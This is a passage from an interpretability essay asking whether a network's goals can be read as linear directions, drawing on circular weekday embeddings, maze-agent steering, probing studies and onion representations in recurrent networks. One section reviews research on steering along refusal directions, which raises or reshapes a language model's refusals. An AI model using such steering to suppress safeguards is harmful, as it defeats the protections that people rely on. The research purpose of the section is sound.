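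Linear steering has had related problems with real activations. When Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations along straight lines between days of the week, the model's predictions jumped between days that are not neighbours (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026).

How often this matters depends on the network's goals. A single direction with a threshold can express 44 of the 128 possible sets of days, counting the empty set and the whole week. These include many of the sets people care about, such as weekdays, weekends and "by Wednesday". But delivery rounds and exercise plans often use sets of spaced-out days, which are not among the 44.

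### How the answer depends on the embedding

So far, the layer has represented the days on a single circle, but Karkada and colleagues' theory of word embeddings predicts that a layer will also contain faster waves. The next pair, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, places each day on a second circle at twice its original angle. The order around this circle is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and back to Monday. Monday and Thursday are neighbours here, so the direction midway between them works as the weekend direction did on the first circle.

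| Day | First circle, midway between Saturday and Sunday | First circle, midway between Monday and Thursday | Second circle, midway between Monday and Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Tuesday | −0.62 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| Thursday | −0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Friday | 0.22 | −0.62 | 0.22 |
| Saturday | 0.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sunday | 0.90 | −0.62 | 0.22 |

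With both circles, a linear readout can pick out any two separate arcs. For an arc with midpoint m that extends a distance r on each side, the function

g(θ) = cos(θ − m) − cos r

is positive inside the arc and negative outside it. Given two separate arcs with functions g₁ and g₂, the function −g₁(θ)g₂(θ) is positive inside either arc and negative everywhere else. A product of two cosines is a sum of cosines, so multiplying out leaves only a constant and multiples of cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The layer already carries these four waves, which makes the whole function a linear readout with a constant added.

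The same argument works for K arcs if the layer contains the first K harmonics (cos θ and sin θ up to cos Kθ and sin Kθ). A linear readout of these can't select more than K arcs, because a sum of such waves crosses zero at most 2K times around the circle and each arc requires two crossings. With two harmonics, a linear readout can express 114 of the 128 sets of days. "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" consists of three separate arcs, so it needs a third harmonic, which is enough for all 128 sets.

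The strength of the faster waves also matters. If the second circle is tiny, a readout has to multiply its coordinates by large weights, which amplifies any noise in them. For "Monday or Thursday", averaging the accepted days ranks them correctly only if the second circle's radius is more than about a third of the first's. Karkada and colleagues derive a formula for the amplitudes when two words' tendency to appear together falls off exponentially with the time between them. Under this formula, the second wave always has more than half the amplitude of the first, so averaging would work. They compared the formula with embeddings of months and historical years, so it may not give the right amplitudes for weekdays in a particular layer of a language model.

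A plot of the two strongest components can hide all of this. A researcher who sees a neat circle might treat the other components as noise and conclude that no direction expresses the goal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah warned against dismissing components this way, writing that what looks like noise "may be essential to achieving the correct geometry". Karkada and colleagues find that linear probes can recover the year from the waves that represent historical time, and that each faster, weaker wave included makes the estimate more precise.

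*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries in word statistics. It mentions saddle-shaped embeddings, in which a wave that rises and falls twice per turn bends a circle up and down. It also derives a sphere on which language models represent celestial objects, with functions called spherical harmonics in place of the waves. The harmonics that vary most slowly are the ordinary three coordinates, so a direction with a threshold picks out a single round patch of sky. A goal of observing either of two distant patches would need harmonics that vary faster.

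Curvature can also make a region easier to read. If a network encodes a quantity along a straight line, a direction with a threshold can pick out only values above or below that threshold. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters on a curve, and Gurnee and colleagues found features on it that were active for intermediate ranges, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Each of these features is a linear readout with a threshold. So a goal of keeping a quantity within limits might be easier to describe with directions if the network represented the quantity on a curve.

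### The same region in different networks and layers

Many shops like prices that end in 9. On a number line from 0 to 999, these prices are 100 separate points, and no direction along the line can pick them out. If the numbers are wrapped around a circle, with ten numbers to each turn, these prices all fall on the same point, and a single direction is enough to pick them out.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether networks represent numbers in a way that makes such sets linearly readable. The researchers trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. The embeddings in every model had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by each period, scoring them so that 0 was chance and 100 was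 perfect. The probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older recurrent network, although the LSTM's wave of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

They attribute the difference to how widely the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit are scattered. In a simplified version of their example, the embedding of a number is its last digit plus B times the rest of the number, so 18 becomes 8 + B. If B is 0.01, every price ending in 9 has an embedding between 9 and 9.99, above those of all other prices. If B is 1, 9 and 18 have the same embedding, and no readout can tell them apart. The average spacing between last digits is the same in both cases, so the periodic signal is equally strong. In the trained LSTM, variation among numbers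 with the same last digit swamped the signal in a similar way. Finding a circle's frequency in a network therefore doesn't show that a linear readout can use it.

The LSTM's probes stayed at chance unless the researchers added residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. When they replaced each number in the training text with a random one, the transformer's embeddings kept their waves, but its probe scores fell to chance. If two of these networks aimed at prices that end in 9, we might be able to state the goal as a direction in one network's number embeddings but not in the other's.

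The geometry can also change within a single network. According to Karkada and colleagues, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) studies a language model that answers questions such as "What month is 11 months after April?" It finds that layer 18 represents the sum, here 4 + 11 = 15, on planes with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fine-tuning on the task sharpened these patterns but not those with other periods.

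March is one point on a circle of twelve months, but it corresponds to the sums 3, 15 and 27, which lie at three different places on a circle with a period of ten. The sum 13, which means January, lies at the same place as 3 on all three planes, so no readout of those planes alone, linear or not, could express a goal of arriving in March. The model would need information about the tens digit from elsewhere in the layer, or a later layer that converts the sum back into a month.

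A description of a goal as linear or nonlinear is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer. "Monday or Thursday" is nonlinear in a layer that carries one circle, but linear in a layer that also carries a strong enough second circle. Likewise, when a goal statement built from directions fails, the researcher may only have chosen the wrong layer or left out some of the layer's components.

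### The objection from later linear maps

A defender of linear goal statements can argue that a suitable direction must exist somewhere in the network. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a simple nonlinear one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes a passage from *Toy Models of Superposition* explaining that if a layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select that feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear representation would take more than one. At the end of the network, another linear map usually turns the last activation into a score for each possible action. The difference between the scores for "book this slot" and "keep looking" is then a projection onto a direction, up to a scale and a constant. If the network has a goal, that direction seems to represent it.

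One problem is that the network can decode the goal over several steps. Garg and colleagues separate the claim that a layer embeds its features linearly from the claim that a linear function can decode them. If at most k of m features are active at once, a layer can store them in a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k), provided that later computation can decode them nonlinearly. The number needed changes if the decoding must also be linear. A network with many layers could therefore use features that no single linear map recovers.

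Even so, the network must eventually choose an action, so some direction in a late layer probably does encode its choice. But knowing that direction may tell us very little about the goal. Suppose the scheduling network passes the circle of days to two neurons, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first neuron's input is cos θ − 0.8, which is 0.2 on Monday and negative on every other day, since even Tuesday and Sunday have a cosine of only 0.62. The second neuron's input is cos(θ − 6π/7) − 0.8, which is 0.2 on Thursday and negative on every other day. The sum of their outputs is therefore 0.2 on Monday and Thursday and 0 on every other day. This sum is a linear readout of the second layer, so the objection is right that such a direction exists in this network.

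If we change the first neuron's weights so that it responds to Saturday instead of Monday, the network's goal becomes "Thursday or Saturday", but the second layer's readout and everything after it stay the same. "The network acts to raise this sum" is true of both networks, so it doesn't distinguish their goals. The sum indicates only that a day is acceptable. To find out which days are acceptable, we have to trace the readout back to the circle, where the goal region has two separate parts.

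Every direction depends on earlier layers in this way. A direction for food has its meaning only because earlier layers respond to food, and we don't usually call it uninformative. But we can describe food without mentioning what the network chooses to do. Researchers who know a direction only as the one that rises when the network is about to book a slot have not described the goal. They can describe it if they test the direction on every day of the week and find that it rises for Monday and Thursday, but most of that description comes from the list of days, not from the direction.

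Researchers could still use a verdict direction to detect when the network represents an outcome as acceptable, and steering along it might change the network's decision. But they can't predict from the direction's name how the network will treat a case they haven't tested, such as a delivery at midnight between Monday and Tuesday. That depends on how the earlier layers compute the verdict from the delivery's position on the circle.

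Haiku's line breaks provide a real example of a late direction and the region that activates it. Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model chose to start a new line when the word "aluminum" would not fit. The most influential feature was a late one that raised the probability of a line break and lowered that of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs were a feature for saying "aluminum" and one for approaching the end of the line. On its own, the late feature could have been described as "break the line here". The researchers averaged its activation for each combination of word length and remaining space, and found that it was active when the next word was too long to fit. They also found features with the opposite effect that were active only when the next word would barely fit, which is a narrow region of these combinations.

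### Whether trained agents have region goals

These features are about as close as the evidence comes to a region target, but models use them to predict text, not to pursue a goal. The circle experiments by Engels and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues concerned answers to calendar problems. Arghal and colleagues studied an agent with a target square, but changing the model's representation of the grid at a single layer did not redirect the agent. None of these studies identifies a trained agent whose target is known to be a region of a learned feature.

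To test directly for a goal region with two parts, researchers could train an agent to book deliveries on Monday or Thursday, check that it represents the days on a circle, and then move the activation around the circle while the agent decides whether to accept a slot. If the goal is such a region, acceptance should peak near Monday and near Thursday and dip between them. If the goal is instead the direction obtained by averaging those two days, acceptance should peak once, between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the agent accepted both of its target days but the intervention produced neither pattern, it might be relying on the second circle or on some other part of the layer, and the researchers would have to repeat the test with those components included.

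## Goals as nonlinear readouts of several directions

The delivery goals depended on one feature, the day of the week. Many goals depend on two or more features, and the effect of one may depend on another. Suppose a layer represents two features along perpendicular directions, as the strong linear representation hypothesis requires, so that a linear probe can read off their values, a and b. A weighted sum of a and b can still misdescribe the network's goal.

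### Features whose effects do not add

A network that books meeting rooms might accept a room only if it is free (a = 1) and has step-free access (b = 1). This goal is a conjunction, which scores 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Another network might draw up a hospital's night roster with the goal of having exactly one of two doctors on call, where a and b record whether each doctor is on duty. This goal is an exclusive-or, like the staircase light. The table gives both scores for the four combinations of a and b, along with the linear function that best fits each score by least squares when all four are equally common.

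| a | b | Both | Linear fit to "both" | Exactly one | Linear fit to "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the meeting rooms, the fit is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4. It scores the acceptable room highest, and a threshold of 0.5 separates that room from the others. But it ranks a free room with steps above an occupied room with steps, and the network treats those two the same.

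For the roster, the fit has zero weight on both features. Adding the first doctor raises the score by 1 if the second is off duty and lowers it by 1 if the second is on duty, and these effects cancel out. A researcher who relied on the fit would report that the network has no goal concerning who is on call.

The fit also depends on which combinations the researcher samples. If each doctor is on call on 10% of nights, independently of the other, both are on call on only 1% of nights, and the best fit becomes 0.02 + 0.8a + 0.8b. This explains 78% of the variance in the score, which would look good for a probe. But the sum is highest, at 1.62, when both doctors are on call, so a network that chose rosters to maximize it would put both on call every night.

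Some goals depend on the smaller of two quantities. Suppose a network aims to have as many complete pairs of shoes as possible. If a is the number of left shoes and b is the number of right shoes, its score is min(a, b), so it prefers one shoe of each kind to four left shoes and no right ones. A network that maximized the sum a + b would prefer the four left shoes, because 4 is greater than 2.

Other weights don't help. To rank (1, 1) above both (4, 0) and (0, 4), the weights u and v would have to satisfy u + v > 4u and u + v > 4v. Adding these gives 2(u + v) > 4(u + v), which is possible only if u + v is negative, and then one complete pair would score lower than no shoes. A direction can still describe the goal locally. While left shoes outnumber right ones, the network acts to raise b, but this stops being true once the numbers are equal.

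One feature can also switch another on. Suppose a travel planner scores routes by speed on workdays and by scenery at weekends. With s = 1 on workdays and 0 at weekends, its score for a route with speed a and scenery b is s·a + (1 − s)·b. A weighted sum of s, a and b can't capture this, because on any given day s adds the same amount to every route, so the sum ranks the routes in the same order every day. If half of all trips fall on workdays, and speed and scenery vary independently of the day and of each other, the best-fitting sum gives speed and scenery equal weight. Even on a workday, it would choose a route with scenery 4 and speed 0 over one with speed 3 and scenery 0, although the planner would choose the faster route.

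Some nonlinear combinations are easier to express. A room's area is length × width, which ranks rooms in the same order as log(length) + log(width), so a single direction would be enough in a layer that encoded the two logarithms. Re-encoding each feature separately can't make a direction enough for the roster. Suppose u(a) + v(b) ranked the four combinations correctly, where a and b indicate whether the first and second doctors are on duty. Adding the first doctor would then have to increase u when the roster is empty and decrease it when the second doctor is already on duty, which is impossible because u depends only on the first doctor.

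A later layer can still have a direction for any of these goals, as it did for "Monday or Thursday". A neuron like the ones in that example can compute max(0, a − b), and subtracting that from a gives min(a, b). Another can compute max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both features are present, and a + b − 2 max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when exactly one is present. A researcher who has only the earlier layer needs a nonlinear readout, although a flexible enough readout can fit any behaviour.

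### A maze network with two targets

In an early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of dependence on context in a trained agent. Another team had used reinforcement learning to train the agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

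The researchers tried to predict which way the network would go in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. They fitted a logistic regression on three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The network was more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese was nearer. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although the walls make it irrelevant to the best route.

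Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context. Their regression, however, passes a weighted sum of three distances through an S-shaped curve. A network with a single score that adds the pull of the corner to a pull from the cheese that weakens with distance could produce the same results. The behavioural data therefore don't establish that the network switches between two goals. The regression also mispredicts more than a sixth of the choices.

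The researchers also examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In eleven channels, the high activations followed the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the splitting point changed in 40% of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11% of cases.

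They could even redirect the network by changing one activation out of 32,768. Setting a single point in channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. They measured this by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

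We can treat each activation in channel 55 as a direction. A high activation marks a place, and the network moves towards that place rather than acting to raise any of the activations. Whether it should go left or right depends on where the marked place is relative to the agent and the walls, so the effect of a high activation can't be a fixed contribution to a sum.

The researchers then tried to strengthen and weaken each target's pull on the network. They calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting a maze's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner when added but had no effect when subtracted. If the network's choice depended steadily on the projection onto each vector, adding and subtracting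 should both have changed its behavior, unless the probabilities were already near 0 or 1.

Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode where the cheese is, and there is no sign that it sets how strongly the network pursues it. The network also sometimes did not go to the targets that the researchers had created in channel 55, just as it sometimes does not go to real cheese. This suggests that the eleven channels supply one possible destination and that something else determines whether the network goes there, but Mini and colleagues did not find the part of the network that does this.

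### Later experiments on trained agents

An agent trained to pursue a red cross might learn to value only red crosses, or to value redness and crosses separately. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of generalization in 108 maze agents. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. Finally, they let every agent choose between two objects in new mazes, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects and 100 mazes for each pair.

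The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object one score per agent and predicted that the agent would more often reach the object with the higher score. The predictions were correct for 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores, even though the agents had never had to choose between these pairs in training. Agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually mattered more than colour. A strict conjunction doesn't predict this, because an agent that valued only red crosses would have no reason to prefer a blue cross to a blue ring.

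The two-stage agents kept some of the values from their first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, its value became stronger, and the new feature in the second goal gained less value than it otherwise would have. So the features interact during learning, but their learned values could still combine by simple addition.

The scores don't show whether they do, because a score for a whole object can include any interaction between colour and shape. Brown and Young also averaged the scores of all the objects with a given feature, which can hide interactions. If an agent liked red crosses and blue rings but disliked red rings and blue crosses, the averages for red, blue, crosses and rings could all be equal. The scores also wouldn't reveal a switch that depends on distance, since each preference combines the results of 100 mazes.

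*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) redirected an agent by editing its plans. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers used probes to find representations from which it builds plans, then edited these representations to make the agent form and carry out plans of their choice. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to the route of a box succeeded in 56–81%. With randomly initialized probes, the success rates were about 28–34% and 4–32%, respectively. These results show that the agent acts on its plans, but it can take a new route to the same square without having a new goal.

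### Reading a map, a distance and a plan

The language model in the grid world was harder to redirect than the maze network. None of the 456 single-layer edits that Arghal and colleagues tried changed its next move. They had more success reading its activations. Their nonlinear probe did much better than the linear one, which they interpret as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

But the design of the linear probe would produce a gap even if the encoding were linear. Each probe received an activation h and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and had to identify what was in that cell. A linear probe's score for "goal" therefore has the form w·h + px + qy + c. If the goal moves, w·h may change, but by the same amount for every cell, so the probe still ranks the cells in the same order. It couldn't track the goal from one corner to another even if the model encoded the goal's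 row and column exactly linearly, along two directions.

To tell whether the goal is at (x, y), a readout has to check that the goal's column matches x and its row matches y, however the model stores the position. A fairer test would train linear probes to predict the goal's row and column, or a separate linear probe for each cell. Without such a test, the results show that a nonlinear probe can recover a rough map, but not that the model stores it nonlinearly.

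The probes for the distance between the agent and its goal avoided this problem because they didn't make predictions about particular cells. The linear probe did about as well as the nonlinear one. It explained 42% of the variance before the model reasoned about its move and 47% afterwards, compared with 40% and 36% for the nonlinear probe. The nonlinear probe had slightly smaller average errors, of 3.16 steps before reasoning and 2.67 afterwards, compared with 3.40 and 3.13 for the linear probe.

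The best position in these grids is the one closest to the goal, so a natural candidate for a linear goal statement is "the model acts to lower its projection onto the distance direction." The evidence is still weak, because the linear probe explains less than half of the variance and Arghal and colleagues report no experiment that steered the model along this direction.

They also trained small transformers to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best of these got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the reasoning and 41.5% using activations from before it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result for getting all of the first five moves right was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a rather weak baseline here, since routes often continue in a straight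 line and repeating the same move would probably beat 0.1%. So the next move is fairly easy to decode, but the transformers recovered only traces of a longer plan.

The decoded map can help separate the model's goal from its mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid would have been right for the decoded one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the correct square using an inaccurate map, which is more plausible than it having a different goal each time.

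In another of their experiments, the effect of one feature depended on a second. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. A planner whose sole objective is to reach the goal would fetch a key only if there were a door, so its behaviour depends on a combination of features even though its objective does not. The model may have picked up useless keys because it also attaches a little value to keys themselves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it has learned to associate keys with progress in games.

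Features that interact in an agent's behaviour may not interact in its goal. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to change what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions and check whether the interaction disappears.

### One disposition or several

Researchers have also studied the geometry of refusal, a language model's disposition to decline certain requests. A model could refuse without ranking any outcomes, so the results aren't direct evidence about goals, but they help explain what it means to find several directions for the same behaviour. Earlier work had linked refusal to a single direction, but Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found cones of directions. Each cone consists of every combination of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights, and moving an activation along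 any direction in it makes refusal more likely. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

A cone like this could also arise from a linear readout. If a model refused whenever w·h passed some threshold, moving h along any direction at less than a right angle to w would make refusal more likely. Five perpendicular directions can all meet this condition, for example if each has a cosine similarity to w of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Wollschläger and colleagues also imposed other requirements on their directions, so this explanation doesn't account for all of their results.

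They also found that perpendicular directions can influence each other, because later layers combine them nonlinearly. So they searched for pairs of directions where intervening on one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and interpreted them as separate mechanisms. But they had optimized all the directions to produce the same target responses, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

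In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests with missing information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for more context. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a core of features common to many categories and others specific to particular kinds of refusal.

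Comparisons between languages also give mixed results. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted five perpendicular directions in each of three models and found that only the first separated harmful from harmless requests across languages, so they call refusal "effectively one-dimensional" in this setting. However, they did not test whether moving along these directions caused refusals. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Belarusian is close to the one for English, but the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba are not. The Bashkir direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer the researchers used for English, and its signal is strongest several layers later.

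The number of directions may also depend on the wording of the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) links the low-dimensional refusal geometry of a model with about a billion parameters to the repetitive openings of the refusals it was trained on. More varied openings can spread the changes in activations over more dimensions. A model might therefore need more directions simply because it has learned more ways to begin a refusal.

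Counting directions is thus a poor way to count dispositions. Several refusal directions could all contribute to one decision, or each could control a separate response, just as a smoke sensor and a heat sensor can ring the same bell or separate ones. The steering results suggest that these models largely make one decision about whether to refuse, while the reason they give and the style of the refusal vary separately. Researchers could test this by telling a model that it now has a tool it previously lacked. If it stopped refusing requests that need the tool but still refused harmful ones, at least some of the conditions for refusal would be separate, even if they led to the same decision.

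The same question arises for goals. We could say that the travel planner has one goal, with a score of s·a + (1 − s)·b, or that it has two goals and a switch. Both descriptions predict the same choice of route on a given day, but their predictions can differ if the planner can also choose the day. Suppose today is a workday and the fastest route has a speed of 3, while a weekend trip could have scenery of 4. A planner that compares all its options by the single score would postpone the trip to the weekend. A planner that acts only on the goal currently switched on would compare the options by speed, and would leave today if the weekend route were slower.

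## Goals carried by the magnitude of an activation

The roster and the shoe count each depended on two features. A goal that depends on one direction can still fail to fit a linear goal statement if the size of the activation matters in some way other than "more is better".

Under Olah's condition of intensity as scaling, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, an activation's magnitude measures only how strongly a feature is present. In a magnitude code, like the car horn's, the magnitude helps determine what is represented.

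### Targets and bands on one direction

Suppose a warehouse robot's network represents where a parcel ends up by w·h, the projection of its activation h onto a direction w. A value of 0 means an aisle, 2 means the loading bay and 6 means the returns desk. If the network aims to get parcels to the loading bay, we would be wrong to say that it acts to raise w·h, which would mean taking them to the returns desk, or to lower it, which would mean leaving them in an aisle. We need two thresholds, such as 1 and 4, to separate the loading bay from both other places, because its value lies between theirs.

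The network might use the same code to record the robot's current target. A researcher who adds 2w to an activation of 0 would then see the robot head for the loading bay, and might call w the "loading bay direction". If the researcher tried to strengthen this goal by adding 6w, the robot would go to the returns desk instead.

A goal of keeping a quantity within a band also needs two thresholds, but for a different reason. Suppose a network controls a pump and aims to keep a tank between 40% and 60% full, and w·h gives the level as a percentage. Here a larger value means more water, and a linear probe can read the level perfectly. Only the network's evaluation of the level is nonlinear. If the tank was nearly empty whenever researchers watched, they would see the network raise the level and might conclude that it aims for a full tank. They would discover the mistake if they saw the network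 start to drain the tank when it was 90% full.

If the network's score is highest at the middle of the band, it might be −|w·h − 50|. As with the earlier nonlinear goals, a later layer can have a direction for this score. In a layer that represents the level on a curve, one threshold might be enough.

### Onion representations in recurrent networks

The clearest evidence that a trained network can use an activation's magnitude to distinguish things comes from a memory task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30. A GRU reads one token at a time and updates a single state vector, using gates to control how much of the new input enters each coordinate. After reading the whole sequence,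 it has to reproduce it from that state. The networks had states of 48 to 1,024 units, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

They first hypothesised that a network stores the token at each position in a separate linear subspace. If so, replacing the contents of one subspace with those from another sequence's state should change only one token in the output. To find such subspaces, they trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. They found them in the largest networks but not in the small ones. They then hypothesised that the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens in subspaces, which accounted for some of the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

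The third hypothesis came from observing the gates. In a 1,024-unit network, different coordinates stopped admitting input at different positions, which reserved some coordinates for each token. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network recovers the tokens by peeling off one layer at a time.

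A toy model shows how magnitude can encode the order of tokens. Each token's scale is 0.4 times that of the previous one, so if three tokens have perpendicular vectors a, b and c, the sequence b, a, c becomes b + 0.4a + 0.16c. The largest component is b, so the model outputs b. It then receives b as input and subtracts it, which leaves 0.4a + 0.16c, so the next output is a. The method also works for repeated tokens. The sequence b, b, a becomes 1.4b + 0.16a, and subtracting b once leaves 0.4b + 0.16a, so the model outputs b again. A factor below 0.5 guarantees that all the later tokens together never outweigh the current one.

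To test this hypothesis on the GRUs, the researchers learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. The scale for position j was gγʲ + βj + b, where g, γ, β and b were fitted separately for each coordinate. They replaced a token by subtracting its vector and adding the new token's, both multiplied by the scale for that position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each intervention produced the intended sequence.

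| Units | A subspace for each token | A subspace for each pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Only the onion intervention worked on networks of the two smallest sizes. A control that fixed γ and β at 1 reached 21%, so how the scale changes with position matters. Ordinary probes also failed on these networks. With 64 units, a linear probe decoded 1% of sequences from the final state and a small nonlinear probe decoded 4%, while a probe designed to remove one token at a time decoded 97%. A researcher who used only the first two probes might have concluded that the state did not contain the sequence.

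The onion intervention's success is weaker evidence of magnitude codes in the larger networks. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that never received their own outputs, which makes peeling impossible, and the intervention still worked in 92% or more of cases for networks with at least 256 units. They suggest that the fitted scales can imitate other patterns of gates that close in sequence. The difference was clearer at 64 units, where the intervention worked in 87% of cases for networks that received their outputs and 41% for those that did not. Fitting a separate scale for each coordinate also lets a token's vector change direction somewhat between positions, so these may not be pure magnitude codes.

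The small networks used onions partly because they lacked space. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and a separate direction for each would be hard to fit into 64 dimensions, whereas an onion needs only 30. But the 64-unit networks that never received their own outputs as input solved the task perfectly, apparently by storing pairs in linear subspaces. So the small networks did not have to use onions, and the feedback seems to have made onions easier to learn.

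The GRUs remember sequences, but no one has shown that they rank outcomes. An agent could store a plan in the same way, though. Suppose a network plans a van's route that visits a baker, a florist and a school once each, and stores the route using the toy model's scales. The projection onto the florist's direction is 1 if the florist comes first, 0.4 if second and 0.16 if last. If the network aims to reach the florist second, a linear goal statement about this direction wrongly predicts that the florist comes first or last. A statement that the projection should fall between 0.3 and 0.7 correctly predicts that the florist comes second.

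No other direction in the state would work with a single threshold either. If we average over the two orders of the other stops, the state with the florist second lies on a straight line between the state with the florist first and the state with the florist last. A linear score therefore can't be higher for the middle state than for both of the others.

### What normalisation removes

Transformers include a normalisation step that limits how they can use an activation's magnitude. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) notes that most modern transformers apply RMSNorm to the input of every sublayer. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Older models use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the coordinates' mean first. With either method, doubling the whole activation makes practically no difference to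 what the sublayer receives.

If the robot's layer contained only the parcel's location, the next sublayer would receive the same vector for 2w (the loading bay) as for 6w (the returns desk), and the code would fail. But if the layer also contains 3u, where u is a direction perpendicular to w, the two places remain distinguishable. If we simplify normalisation to dividing by length, 2w + 3u becomes 0.55w + 0.83u, and 6w + 3u becomes 0.89w + 0.45u. Normalisation preserves the ratio between the w and u components, so the two locations still produce vectors at different angles.

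The code now depends on u staying the same size. If u triples, 6w + 9u also becomes 0.55w + 0.83u, and the next sublayer receives the same input for a parcel at the returns desk as for one at the loading bay. In a real layer, the other features together could provide a steady reference if the activation's total length doesn't vary much. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports this length at the last token of a prompt, three quarters of the way through seven language models. In the six Llama and Qwen models, its standard deviation was about 6–9% of its mean, averaged over ten collections of text. In Gemma-2-9B it was 53%, so a magnitude code would need a more reliable reference there.

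An onion representation would survive normalisation, because dividing the whole state by its length leaves the ratio of its magnitudes, 1 to 0.4 to 0.16, unchanged. The peeling probe used by Csordás and colleagues included layer normalisation in the part that identifies the token with the largest magnitude, which made the probe train much faster.

An activation's overall length can still affect a transformer indirectly. Each sublayer takes a normalised copy of the activation as input but typically adds its output to the original, so the same output changes the direction of a long activation less than that of a short one.

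### Evidence from transformers and other architectures

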